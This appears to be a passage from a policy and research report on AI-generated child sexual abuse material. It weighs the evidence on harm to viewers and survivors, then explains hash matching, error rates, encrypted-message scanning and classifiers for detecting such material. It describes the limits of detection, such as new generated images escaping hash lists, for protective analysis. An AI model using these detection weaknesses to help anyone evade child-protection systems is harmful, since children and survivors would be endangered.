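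How much this matters depends on how direct the connection is. Someone who trains a model on one survivor's recordings is using that person's abuse to make more sexual images of them. A handful of illegal files among billions in a training set contributes very little to any one generated image, though a survivor may reasonably object even to that use. Ó Ciardha and colleagues blur this difference when they conclude that synthetic material builds on "existing CSAM and/or images of real children", a phrase that covers anything from a recorded rape to a holiday snapshot.

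Some imagery may be made without the abuse of any child and show no recognisable child. A model trained without any abuse images could still produce CSAM by combining ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography, and the face in the picture may resemble nobody. Real children's photographs still went into the training data, and many parents would be appalled at the use. But those photographs contribute just as much to an AI picture of a birthday party, so the parents would mainly be objecting to what the picture shows.

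A generated image can involve no real child, but hardly anyone can check whether that is true. The person who makes the image rarely knows what was in the training data, and an unfamiliar face may still belong to a real child. In practice, a legal exemption for such imagery would depend on the maker's claim that no real child was involved.

### How viewing might raise the risk

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* is the fullest published reply to the claim that such imagery is harmless. It is a narrative review, which interprets a selection of existing work and collects no new data. It lists seven kinds of harm. Three (images of real children, coercion and extortion, and abuse by peers) require a real child as a target, so they have little bearing on a picture of no real child that its maker never shares. Two others are the strain on investigators and the growth of a commercial market.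 The last two are effects on the viewer, and the review describes two routes from viewing into offending.

On one route, a person who uses a lot of legal pornography grows used to it, looks for something more extreme, and arrives at synthetic abuse imagery. On the other, a person has long had a sexual interest in children but been held back by conscience or fear of the law. Synthetic imagery looks safe to them, and using it gradually weakens these restraints. Confusion about the law could make this easier. In a British survey that the review cites, 40 per cent of adults either thought AI CSAM was legal or were unsure.

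The review sets this within the motivation-facilitation model, a well-known theory of sexual offending by the psychologist Michael Seto. In that model, a motive such as sexual interest in children is more likely to lead to an offence when something such as alcohol weakens self-control and when circumstances offer an opportunity. Private, tailored and endlessly available imagery could plausibly both weaken self-control and offer an opportunity.

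This is all reasonable as a hypothesis, and the authors mostly write "may". They also concede that there is scant evidence of a direct link between beliefs that play down harm and the risk of offending. Their conclusion is firmer, though, and appeals to "well-established" mechanisms. They put the burden of proof on anyone who calls AI CSAM harmless. That is a sensible rule for policy because a mistake could harm children, but the evidence about viewers is still missing.

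### What the Protect Children surveys can show

Most of the direct evidence comes from Protect Children, a Finnish non-profit. It arranged for several dark-web search engines to offer an anonymous survey to people who entered terms used only to look for CSAM. *CSAM Users in the Dark Web* (Insoll, Ovaska and Vaaranen-Valkonen, 2021) was the first report of the results. According to the IWF, 44 per cent of the 5,171 respondents said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking direct contact with children, and 37 per cent said they had sought it. Protect Children adds that 52 per cent had feared that viewing might lead to sexual acts against a child.

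A peer-reviewed analysis by Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues, *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online*, followed in 2022. It used answers collected between May and October 2021, when 108,330 people opened the survey, 9,282 began answering and 4,044 submitted it. Removing incomplete answers and people who did not say they used CSAM left 1,546 respondents. Of these, 42 per cent said they had sought contact with children online after viewing CSAM, including 19 per cent who had done so "rarely" and 10 per cent who did so weekly or nearly every time.

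The IWF says the two publications show a "clear link" between viewing, desensitisation and lower inhibition, but Insoll and colleagues did not analyse desensitisation or inhibition as outcomes. The IWF also reports that 58 per cent of the 1,546 feared committing sexual acts against children, but the question was about acts against "a child or another human". The later paper does little to confirm the earlier report, because both drew on the same survey and their samples probably overlap.

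The surveys show that a substantial number of people who look for CSAM also say they approach children, so police who find one kind of conduct have good reason to check for the other. The surveys cannot establish how common this is among all CSAM users. The 2022 analysis included only about 1 in 70 of the people who opened the survey. People worried about their own behaviour may have been more willing to answer, while those with the most to hide may have closed the page. Insoll and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have concealed offences and others may have invented them. The researchers also did not ask why respondents had sought contact or whether they meant to meet the child.

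The surveys are even weaker evidence about cause, because they have no comparison group. The 2021 report can't show what share of its respondents would have sought contact with a child if they had never viewed CSAM. If that share were 37%, the same as in the survey, viewing made no difference. If it were 20%, viewing nearly doubled it, and if it were 50%, viewing reduced it. The survey results are consistent with all three. Asking what people did "after viewing" doesn't help much, since someone may have been approaching children for years before seeing any CSAM.

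The strongest hint of an effect is that frequent viewers were more likely to have sought contact. The averages in the table are on a scale from 1 (never sought contact) to 5 (sought contact nearly every time after viewing).

| How often respondents viewed | Had ever sought contact | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Occasionally | 23.2% | 1.42 |
| Once a month | 57.7% | 1.99 |
| Several times a month | 57.3% | 2.05 |
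| Weekly | 56.0% | 2.07 |
| Daily | 60.6% | 2.49 |

This could mean that viewing raises the risk, or that a strong sexual interest in children leads some people both to view more and to seek contact. The share who had ever sought contact hardly changes between monthly and daily viewers, which fits poorly with the idea that each additional viewing adds to the risk.

Another result shows why such associations should not be read as causes. Of the respondents who had never told anyone about their CSAM use, 24 per cent had sought contact with a child, compared with 60 per cent of those who had told someone close to them. Even after the researchers adjusted for the other answers, having told someone was associated with a larger increase in contact-seeking than weekly viewing was. It is implausible that confiding in someone makes people approach children. People in the most trouble may be more likely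 to confide, or some people may be more willing to admit things, whether to a friend or in a survey. That willingness could also inflate the association between viewing and contact-seeking.

These surveys also covered CSAM in general, at a time when realistic image generators were barely available. Applying their findings to AI CSAM requires the further assumption that synthetic images affect viewers as recordings do. That may be right, particularly when viewers can't tell the two apart.

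The survey that Soloveva presents did ask about AI. It ran from June 2025 to January 2026 and had 20,592 adult respondents. Ofcom's *New research to support global efforts to tackle child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that 29 per cent had viewed AI CSAM and 10 per cent had created it. Protect Children's *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* (2026) says 35 per cent had done at least one of these. If all three figures are percentages of the same group, only about 4 per cent had done both, and most of those who created AI CSAM denied having viewed any. That is hard to believe, so either the figures are percentages of different groups or some respondents answered carelessly. Some respondents also warned that AI CSAM could lead people towards abuse. They may be speaking from experience, but the survey did not follow anyone over time to see whether this happened.

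### More cautious research

Studies of detected offenders give a different picture, partly because they count different things. Insoll and colleagues cite earlier estimates of the overlap between CSAM offending and contact offending that range from 1 to 85 per cent. *Legal revision of “child pornography” (§184b German Criminal Code)* summarises the best-known meta-analysis, which pooled studies covering 4,464 online sexual offenders and found that one in eight had a known contact offence. In the studies that also asked offenders about their past, the figure was 55 per cent, so official records clearly miss many contact offences. But both figures describe offences committed before the conviction for images or alongside it, and some people start using CSAM only after they have abused a child. The German article concludes that research has not shown a direct effect of viewing on other sexual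 offences against children, but that a catalytic effect remains possible.

The low end of the range comes from Switzerland, where Endrass, Urbaniok and colleagues (2009), in *The consumption of Internet child pornography and violent and sex offending*, checked the criminal records of 231 men six years after a police operation against users of child sexual abuse material. Eleven had an earlier conviction for a sexual or violent offence.

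Follow-up studies are more useful for judging escalation because they track what people do next. D'Urso and Giuliani (2026), in *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism*, reviewed 29 studies and found that men caught only for online offences later committed far fewer known contact offences than men who already had a contact offence. When men in the online-only group reoffended sexually, they mostly returned to CSAM. In one sample of 80 men, 15 per cent had committed a new sexual offence after five years, and 9 per cent had committed a new CSAM offence. Confidential treatment programmes in Germany, where clients could report offences unknown to police, also found that contact offending was uncommon and that a return to CSAM was much more frequent.

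If viewing usually led to contact abuse, these numbers should be higher, but they do not rule out that viewing raises the risk for some people. Arrest, supervision or therapy may have stopped some men from abusing a child, and the treatment studies lost many participants. One programme offered an assessment to 122 people and obtained complete one-year data from nine. D'Urso and Giuliani say that existing study designs cannot establish causal pathways.

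Men who commit both image and contact offences also differ from men who offend only with images in ways that could explain the overlap. *Understanding Variations Among Individuals With Child Sexual Exploitation Material Offences* (Baskurt, O'Donaghy and Babchishin, 2026) compared 238 men who had offended only with images and 94 who had also committed contact offences, then combined the results with earlier studies. The men with both kinds of offence had more prior offences and identified more strongly with children emotionally. A man with a long criminal record may be more likely to abuse a child regardless of what he watches.

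Research on fictional material is more relevant to imagery of no real child, but very little exists. Lievesley, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*, found little data on how people attracted to children use such material. Studies in related fields appeared to show no meaningful association between fantasy material and sexual aggression. This gives some reason to doubt that fictional material is generally dangerous, but results for other groups of users may not apply to people attracted to children, or to imagery that passes for a photograph.

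Harper and Lievesley's *Exploring the ownership of child-like sex dolls* compared doll owners with non-owners among people attracted to children. Owners were less sexually preoccupied and reported less arousal at hypothetical abuse scenarios, but they showed more sexually objectifying behaviour and expected to enjoy sexual encounters with children more. Supporters of the substitution argument could cite the first two findings, and opponents the last two. The study measured attitudes at only one point in time, so the differences may have existed before anyone bought a doll. Harper and Lievesley found no evidence that owners posed a greater risk, but acknowledge that they had not defined "child" for participants, some of whom may have had a doll that resembled an older teenager.

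In the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, a National Crime Agency official says that AI CSAM "fuels and escalates offending". The published research does not establish this, nor does it establish that the material is safe. The effect may well differ between people, so a study that found no average effect could miss some people whom the material makes more dangerous.

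### Whether it replaces recordings of abuse

No published study appears to have measured whether AI CSAM displaces recordings of real abuse. The Australian review *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* covered research from January 2010 to March 2024 and found 33 empirical studies, all about using AI to prevent or disrupt abuse. None examined how offenders use AI. The IWF is correct that there is no evidence that AI CSAM reduces harm, but with so little research, the lack of evidence is a poor guide to whether anyone has looked for it.

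Displacement would protect children only if viewers replaced recordings with synthetic imagery rather than using both, demand for new recordings then fell, and the people who make recordings abused fewer children as a result. The last step is especially doubtful, because an adult who abuses a child at home and films it may not be doing so for a market.

The existing evidence is mainly about viewers. Most of the Stop It Now callers who had accessed AI images had also seen other CSAM, and most of the AI CSAM viewers in Soloveva's survey used material derived from existing recordings. Neither result shows whether viewers switch from recordings to AI images, because someone may have seen recordings in the past and given them up. The survey is also poorly suited to finding people who have switched. It recruited respondents while they were searching the dark web for CSAM, and a person content with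 images made on a home computer would have had less reason to search.

Some sellers now offer AI images in place of photographic CSAM, which is slightly better evidence of displacement. But they may have switched only because synthetic images are cheaper to produce, and there is no sign that fewer children were abused.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues mention research that advocates of substitution could cite. A 2011 study of the Czech Republic, among others, suggested that wider access to pornography, including CSAM, may go together with fewer sexual offences, including those against children. Comparisons over time within a whole country are hard to interpret, and Czech society changed enormously after communist rule ended. Changes in policing, family life and people's willingness to report abuse could all have affected the figures. The data also concern easier access to CSAM that included recordings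 of real children, so even a genuine fall in offences would not show that viewers had replaced those recordings with something else.

The review rejects a comparison with the supervised supply of drugs to addicted people. A clinic can control the dose and watch the patient, whereas people use AI CSAM unsupervised, in unlimited amounts, and sometimes in online communities that encourage them. This is a good objection to tolerating AI CSAM as it exists, but a weaker one to a controlled treatment, if anyone ever devises one.

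Researchers could get better evidence without an experiment that exposed anyone to CSAM. Seized computers often show when files arrived. Police could give only these dates to researchers, who could check whether suspects acquired fewer recordings after they began to make synthetic images. This would cover only people who were caught, but it would be the first direct measurement.

### Investigators' time and survivors' distress

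The imagery does some harm regardless of its effect on viewers. When police find a realistic picture of an unknown child, they have to consider that the child may be real and still in danger. If the child does not exist, the search takes time away from other cases. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* also notes that offenders can use AI to alter genuine recordings, erasing details that investigators use to find a victim, such as those of a room.

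The review and the IWF both describe this burden, but neither estimates the hours or cases lost. The burden may be modest by volume, because recognised AI images are a small part of the IWF's caseload, but a few difficult pictures can take up a disproportionate amount of an investigator's time. British police already safeguard more than 1,200 children a month in connection with online sexual abuse, according to the National Crime Agency official, so the delay does real harm.

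This harm depends on the imagery being realistic, unlabelled and in circulation. A reliable label would remove much of the harm, as would a style that nobody could mistake for a photograph. A picture kept on its maker's computer takes up none of investigators' time until they seize the computer.

The prospect of misuse can itself harm survivors. Over a year, the survivor known as Megan became increasingly distressed that someone might alter her images with AI. In the Canadian survivors' survey, two-thirds named the endless circulation of their images as a central source of trauma. Survivors usually cannot find out whether a particular model was trained on recordings of their abuse, so being told that a new picture shows no real child may not comfort them much. Their distress would not by itself justify banning every fictional depiction, but it is a direct harm of models trained on recorded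 abuse, whether or not anyone goes on to offend.

### Conclusions that need no claim about offending

Sexual imagery of an identifiable child wrongs that child whatever its viewers go on to do, so the case against it does not depend on predicting their behaviour. The same is true of training a model on recordings of abuse, because this puts a survivor's abuse to a new use that the survivor never agreed to.

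The best non-psychological argument against realistic images of no real child is that hotlines and police cannot reliably tell them from photographs. A legal market in them would therefore make recordings of real abuse easier to hide and lead investigators to spend more time searching for children who do not exist. This argument supports treating photorealistic images like photographs. It does not extend to drawings that nobody would mistake for photographs, so banning those would need other grounds. Whether the argument justifies punishing private possession is partly a constitutional question.

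If a suspect possesses synthetic imagery, police have good reason to find out whether he has access to children, but the imagery alone is poor evidence that he has abused a child or will. Clinicians have no basis for recommending AI CSAM to a patient as an outlet. Ó Ciardha and colleagues leave room for research into some carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AI CSAM, that might help certain people to live without offending. They would require that it neither depict real children nor derive from images of them, which would be hard to guarantee with current image generators.

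## Matching known images by hash

Large platforms find most known abuse images by comparing hashes of uploads with hashes of images that analysts have already confirmed. Hashes are short digital fingerprints, which removal services such as Report Remove also use, and they let the software find a match without a copy of the original picture. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed the best-known system, PhotoDNA, in 2009. Hash matching works better against the problem of that era, when the same pictures circulated for years, than against AI tools that make new images on request.

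### From a confirmed image to a report

An analyst first looks at an image, decides whether it is illegal and grades it. Software then computes the hash. At the IWF, at least two people review each image or video before its hash is added to the list, according to its *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025). Companies that subscribe to the list receive only the hashes.

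When someone uploads a picture, the platform computes its hash in the same way and compares it with every hash on the list. Usually nothing matches and the upload goes ahead. If there is a match, the platform can hold the picture back while a moderator checks it. If the moderator confirms it is CSAM, the platform removes it and, if it is an American company, must report it to NCMEC. Amazon says its storage service Amazon Photos works this way, with people verifying the matches that software finds. The service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025.

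Some platforms act on a match without a moderator. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026) presents this as an advantage because a platform can remove the content before anyone has to see it. This spares both the moderator and the child, whose abuse is not seen by another person. But acting automatically is safe only if matches are almost never wrong, which depends on the kind of hash and how the platform compares hashes.

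For the related problem of intimate images shared without consent, Britain's *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice* allow a platform to remove an item at once if it has enough confidence in its matching, and otherwise require it to review the item. Moderators should still check an appropriate proportion of what the software detects.

### Identical files and similar pictures

Software computes a cryptographic hash from the exact data in a file. Global Child Exploitation Policy lists MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 as the types that child-protection organisations commonly use. Identical files always get the same hash, and files that differ in any way get unrelated ones, so a match is practically certain to be right. However, cryptographic hashing cannot match copies that look the same but contain different data. These copies are common because many services save their own version of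 each picture.

A perceptual hash depends on how a picture looks, so pictures that look alike get similar hashes. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) explains that PhotoDNA makes a small greyscale version of the picture, divides it into parts and records measurements of each. Many systems count the bits that differ between two hashes and treat the pictures as a match if the count does not exceed a chosen threshold.

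The table shows an invented example with hashes of 16 bits.

| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the listed image |
|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | – |
| Another copy of it | 1011 0110 1110 0100 | 2 |
| Harmless picture with a similar layout | 1001 0010 1010 1111 | 4 |
| Unrelated picture | 0010 1011 0110 1100 | 7 |

With a threshold of one bit, the software misses the copy. With a threshold of three, it finds the copy and ignores the other two pictures, and with a threshold of five, it also flags the harmless picture. Of the 65,536 possible 16-bit hashes, 697 are within three bits of the listed one and 6,885 are within five. Raising the threshold from three bits to five therefore makes a chance match about ten times as likely.

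Real hashes are much longer, which makes accidental matches far rarer. PDQ, an algorithm that Facebook released publicly in 2019, produces 256 bits. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of them on average, and its developers regarded a difference of 30 or fewer as a good sign of a match. PhotoDNA measures the overall distance between two sets of 144 numbers instead of counting differing bits. It also needs a threshold, but Microsoft has not published one. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, leaves the choice to whoever runs the system, because tightening the threshold to flag fewer harmless pictures also misses more copies.

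### Why most matches can be wrong

How many flagged pictures really are abuse images depends on three numbers:

- r is the share of abuse images that the software catches.
- p is the share of all uploads that are abuse images.
- f is the false positive rate, the share of harmless uploads that the software flags.

The share of flagged items that really are abuse images is called precision:

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

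The fraction is the proportion of uploads flagged by the software that are abuse images. Its numerator is the share of all uploads that are abuse images and that the software flags. Its denominator is that share plus the share of all uploads that are harmless but that the software flags.

Suppose a company scans a billion images, of which 1,000, or one in a million, are abuse images. If r is 0.9, the software catches 900 of them. If f is 1 in 10,000, it also flags about 100,000 harmless images. Precision is 900 divided by 100,900, or just under 1 per cent, so more than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong. Precision is this low despite the low false positive rate because there are about a million times as many harmless images as abuse images.

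The next table keeps r and p the same and changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Abuse images flagged | Harmless images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 10 | 99% |

In practice, tightening the threshold would lower r somewhat, but this is usually a good trade-off on web-scale data. If r fell from 0.9 to 0.75 in the last row, the company would miss another 150 abuse images, but precision would stay at about 99 per cent.

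The same software can be much more precise on one set of images than on another. On a suspect's seized computer with 100,000 pictures, 1,000 of them abuse images, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about ten false flags alongside 900 correct ones. Precision would be 99 per cent, because abuse images are 10,000 times as common there as in the first example. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless the vendor also gives the share of abuse images in the test data.

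A loose threshold on data from the public web will mostly flag harmless pictures. At Amazon, 99.60 per cent of the flagged pictures were false positives. If a company reports every match without checking it, some reports may name innocent people.

Human review solves much of this problem, but it takes time. At ten seconds a picture, checking the 100,900 flagged images in the example would take about 280 hours. That's manageable once, but a platform that received a billion pictures every day would need about 35 people reviewing full time. Steinebach warns that at this scale even modest error rates would overwhelm reviewers. Review therefore works best when the threshold for a match is fairly strict.

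### How accurate the deployed systems are

The European Commission told the European Parliament in 2023 that PhotoDNA's false positive rate was no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, trace the figure to a 2019 report by Farid, which did not explain how he arrived at it. They also quote requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, which included the same maximum rate. The figure that the Commission presented as a test result may therefore have begun as a design target.

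Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared the PhotoDNA hashes of every pair among 202,599 celebrity portraits, using two thresholds that earlier researchers had recommended. One pair of different pictures matched at the stricter threshold, and 32 pairs did at the looser one. PhotoDNA also missed 24 per cent of near-identical pictures at the strict threshold and 18 per cent at the loose one, although the 2008 requirements allowed it to miss only 1 per cent. Among the same number of pictures without people, it produced no false matches.

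They conclude that PhotoDNA falls short of the claimed accuracy by many orders of magnitude. Whether that is right depends on whether the claimed 1 in 50 billion is a rate per comparison or per upload. They found one false match among more than 20 billion pairs of portraits. That is roughly 1 in 20 billion comparisons, which is fairly close to the claim, though one match is far too few to establish a rate. But a platform compares each upload with its whole list, and the IWF's list alone has about 3 million image hashes. If each comparison had a 1 in 50 billion chance of a false match, each upload would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance. A billion harmless uploads would then produce about 60,000 false flags, whereas a rate of 1 in 50 billion uploads would produce almost none. Legislators who rely on the figure should ask whether it is per comparison or per upload.

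The false-match rate for ordinary pictures is probably much lower than 1 in 16,000, because celebrity portraits mostly show a face from the front and look more like one another than a holiday snapshot looks like anything on an abuse list. The measured miss rate may also be too high, because the near-identical pictures included separate photos of the same person in almost the same pose, which a system for finding copies doesn't have to match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold CSAM to let them test on it, but none had agreed by the time they submitted the paper. Until one does, outsiders can only estimate the error rates of a system that companies use to accuse people of a serious crime.

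Meta's own figures look much better. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite a false positive rate of 0.12 per cent after appeals in 2024. This is presumably a share of the items Meta acted on, since 0.12 per cent of all uploads would mean 1.2 million mistakes per billion. The rate suggests that strict thresholds and review can keep precision very high. But it includes only mistakes found through appeals, and some people may not appeal against an accusation of this kind even when it is false.

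### Who decides what is on the list

A wrong entry on the list does more harm than a chance error, because the software flags every copy of that picture on every platform that uses the list. A moderator may also hesitate to overrule a hotline, particularly if the person in the picture could be 17 or 19.

The IWF's work on police files shows why a hash list needs its own checks. British police keep seized material in the Child Abuse Image Database, and in 2025 IWF staff assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from it. They judged a significant proportion not to be criminal, either because the content fell below the legal threshold or because they could not be certain it showed a child. If the IWF had added all the police files to its list, platforms would have blocked lawful pictures. A quality assurance team that reports to a different director also checks the assessors' work.

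By the end of 2025, the IWF's hash list held 3,224,085 hashes, 3,049,074 of images and 175,011 of videos, according to its *All-time hash data*. Staff had added 317,101 during the year. NCMEC and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection keep their own lists. The IWF also exchanges hashes with the British police database, so social networks can block a picture found on a seized phone, and officers may learn more about a picture that an analyst found online.

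Sharing hashes between countries is harder because the same picture can be illegal in one and lawful in another. The IWF attaches details to each hash, such as the type of activity shown, so that a company can select the hashes of images that are illegal where it operates. The details also fit Interpol's Baseline standard, which covers material that the IWF describes as illegal in all 196 member countries. A list restricted to the Baseline would suit a global platform that wants few disputes, but would leave out much material that is illegal in Britain.

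A hash list protects children only where companies use it. Fifty-four members of the IWF subscribed to its hash lists in 2025. Some other companies presumably use NCMEC's list instead, so the number doesn't show how many platforms check uploads against a hash list.

### What matching can do about AI imagery

The IWF adds realistic AI images to its hash list just as it does photographs. Platforms can then block copies without having to work out whether the images are AI-generated. If the 8,029 AI images and videos that the IWF confirmed in 2025 were all new to the list, they made up about 2.5 per cent of the year's additions.

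Hash matching helps most with AI imagery that people share. Fake videos of known survivors and sets that sellers offer to many customers can do much of their harm through copies. The IWF's hash data also records which items analysts have identified as AI-generated. If police find one of these items on a suspect's computer, they could learn straight away from a match that an analyst has judged it to be AI-generated. They would still have to find out whether it was made from photos of a real child, but they might avoid trying to locate a room that never existed.

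Developers also use hash lists to clean training data, where a loose matching threshold does little harm. This method misses abuse images not already on a list.

A third use of hash matching is to act on children's own removal requests. According to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), NCMEC's Take It Down uses perceptual hashes, so partner platforms can also detect copies that are not identical files. A girl whose classmate has made a fake nude of her can have it blocked even if no hotline has seen it. Submissions to Report Remove, which offers similar help, rose by 66 per cent in 2025, according to the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*.

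Videos take more work to match than still images. PhotoDNA's video version picks out key frames, still images that each represent part of the video, and compares those. Facebook and YouTube have developed their own tools, and *Do You See What I See?* reports that Adobe, Tumblr and Reddit used YouTube's. Checking more frames also creates more chances of error. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 per frame, a harmless video with 100 key frames would have about a 1 per cent chance of at least one false match, if the errors were independent. A platform can avoid most false matches by requiring several frames to match.

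Hash matching cannot detect a newly generated image, because the image is not yet on any list. At ten seconds per image, one computer could generate as many images in about five weeks as the IWF's staff added to the list in all of 2025. Hiring more analysts would get images onto the list sooner, but the analysts could not keep up with that rate. Even if every image were listed as soon as it was found, someone would still have to find the first copy, and by then a fake nude may have spread around a school.

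How much this matters depends on what share of AI CSAM consists of copies, and nobody seems to have published a figure. Platforms could produce one fairly easily by counting how many of their matches are to hashes the IWF has labelled as AI-generated.

### Encrypted messages and scanning on the device

With end-to-end encryption, a company's servers cannot see images to match them against known hashes. Meta introduced it on Messenger in December 2023. The IWF says that reports of CSAM then fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.9 million, in a year. The fall is good evidence that Meta could detect less, and the IWF rightly does not interpret it as a fall in abuse. But police did not necessarily lose 6.9 million leads, because many reports concern pictures that many people have already shared.

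The IWF's answer is "upload prevention". Before encryption, the sender's phone computes the picture's hash and checks it against a list of hashes of known abuse images. If the hash matches, the phone does not send the picture; otherwise it encrypts and sends it as usual. The list can be stored on the phone, or the phone can send a protected query to a server. When a server is used, a technique called private set intersection lets the phone and server find out whether they hold the same hash without revealing anything else to each other.

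Apple planned a similar system in 2021 for photos being uploaded to iCloud. An account would have needed about 30 matches, according to Apple's engineers, before anyone at the company could decrypt and review the pictures. This threshold gives strong protection against chance errors. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a user with 10,000 harmless photos would expect one false match, and 30 would be extremely unlikely. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the risk might be higher for someone with hundreds of very similar photos. Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism from privacy and security experts.

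Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel argue that scanning on the device would remain highly problematic even with a perfect hash, because a government could extend it to political dissent or use it to identify whistleblowers. The IWF replies that independent bodies control the lists under strict rules and add only criminal material. Those rules protect well against mistakes and against a company with its own agenda, but less well against a parliament that changes them. The public also cannot inspect the lists, because the pictures are illegal to look at. Abuse by any one government would be harder if phones blocked a picture only after hotlines in at least two countries had listed it.

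Supporters also point out that phones already check content before encryption. WhatsApp warns users about suspicious links, and its app fetches a preview of a web page before sending the link. These features show that the method is technically possible, which some companies have disputed. They are a weaker reason for people to accept it, because a virus check protects the phone's owner from somebody else, while a CSAM check treats the owner as a possible offender. heise online's *Missing Link* compares the proposal to the upload filters that EU legislators approved, with restrictions, after long arguments about copyright.

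Opinion polls are also inconclusive. In a 2021 ECPAT survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries, more than 75 per cent thought that detecting child sexual abuse was at least as important as personal privacy. That figure includes people who thought the two equally important, and it is easier to agree with a general principle than to accept a scanner on one's own phone.

As with nudity blockers, the loss of privacy depends largely on whether the phone reports what it finds. If it only blocks the picture, a false match stops the user from sending one photo, although no moderator can correct the mistake. If the phone also reports the match, someone has to look at the picture, which breaks the promise that only the sender and recipient can read a message. The IWF proposes only blocking. This would not restore the reports it says have been lost because of Messenger's encryption, or give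 police new leads, but it would stop copies from spreading, which matters a good deal to survivors.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, cannot impose either version. It said on 16 November 2026 that it has no power to regulate devices (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). There is a separate dispute over whether EU law permits companies to scan private messages at all.

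AI-generated imagery weakens the case for scanning phones by hash, because hash matching would miss newly generated pictures. Detecting them would require software on the phone to estimate whether every private photo its owner sends is abuse material. Ofcom's new rules, due to take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, require large platforms to look for previously unseen material only in what users share publicly.

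## Detecting new images, synthetic images and grooming messages

To find an abuse image that is on no hash list, software has to judge what the picture shows. A classifier does this by estimating how likely a file is to belong to a class it has learned from examples. Platforms use classifiers to look for new CSAM and for grooming in messages, and investigators would like one that reliably tells AI images from photographs. These three tasks need different training data, and their errors harm different people.

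### Training on images that researchers may not see

Someone building a detection model would normally collect thousands of labelled examples, look through them and check the model's mistakes by eye. With CSAM, this is illegal for almost everyone except police, hotlines and a few other authorised bodies.

The Polish hotline Dyżurnet and NASK, the research institute that runs it, found a way to work within that limit. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) explains that hotline staff labelled the images, which stayed on an isolated server. The researchers ran their programs there remotely without seeing any illegal images, and got back only totals, such as how many images a model had classified correctly.

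They also split the task between two models. One estimates the ages of the people in a picture, and the other detects whether the picture is sexually explicit. The system classifies an image as CSAM only if it appears to show a child and is explicit. The second model has to detect more than nudity, because many lawful pictures show naked children, for example on a beach.

Dividing the task lets developers use lawful training data for much of it. They can train an age estimator on ordinary photographs and use adult pornography to train the other model to recognise explicit images. But when Gutfeter and colleagues added only adult pornography to their training data, their model did worse on the hotline's images than it had without it. Adding both pornography and ordinary photographs of people gave the best result.

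*Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) describes a classifier that identifies abuse files from their file paths (file and folder names) without analysing the pictures. On hard drives it had not been trained on, it caught over 90 per cent of the abuse files, and over 90 per cent of the files it flagged were abuse files. The method is better suited to seized computers than to platforms, which usually receive a picture without its folder.

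Discord, a chat platform, adapted a general model already trained to connect pictures with words, and released the resulting tool for free. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) says the tool detected known and new CSAM "with positive results", but gives no error rates.

### How often these classifiers are wrong

The best Polish model for detecting explicit content correctly classified 90.17 per cent of 7,688 images. The test did not include age estimation, which is also needed to identify abuse images. If each step correctly flagged 90 per cent of abuse images, and their errors were independent, both would flag about 81 per cent.

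Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed images from false flags. Gutfeter and colleagues' scores for a slightly earlier version of the model imply that it missed about 11 per cent of explicit images and wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the others. At that rate, a platform would get about 90,000 false flags for every million harmless uploads.

The real number should be much lower, because this test was unusually hard. Most of the images came from reports to the hotline, and almost half of the non-explicit ones showed nudity or mild erotica. But some versions of the model also flagged ordinary photographs of people eating or near a bed. The test does not reliably show how well the model protects boys, because they were only about 3 per cent of the people marked in the pictures. It also gave no separate result for AI-generated images. A classifier should in principle recognise a realistic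 AI image as readily as a photograph, but this needs testing.

Commercial tools operate on a far larger scale. Thorn sells one called Safer, which more than 80 platforms use. According to Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026), customers processed 415.4 billion files with it in 2025. Safer matched about 1.5 million of them to known CSAM and flagged another 3.84 million as possibly new CSAM. When a moderator confirms that a flagged file is CSAM, its hash can go on a list of known material, so a classifier has to find each image only once.

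Thorn does not say how many of the 3.84 million flags were correct. If every file went through the classifier, it flagged about one in 108,000, so its false positive rate was at most that. This would be an excellent rate, but most of the flags could still be wrong if new CSAM was rare enough among the files. Some customers may use only hash matching, in which case the classifier checked fewer files and its false positive rate could be higher.

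Companies that scan private messages under a temporary EU law have to report their errors. Google and the social app Yubo both told the European Commission that they use classifiers to find new CSAM, but Google gave an error rate only for hash matching. In 2024, its reviewers rejected 0.54 per cent of the items that hash matching flagged. Yubo's moderators took no action on 13 per cent of the cases flagged as new CSAM or grooming that year, down from 20 per cent in 2023. The services are very different, but the large gap is consistent with a classifier's flag being weaker evidence than a hash match.

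None of these figures shows how much new CSAM the classifiers missed on the platforms, because nobody checks all the files they don't flag. Hotlines such as the IWF could help measure this by running the main commercial classifiers on newly confirmed images before adding them to a hash list, then publishing the share that each classifier caught.

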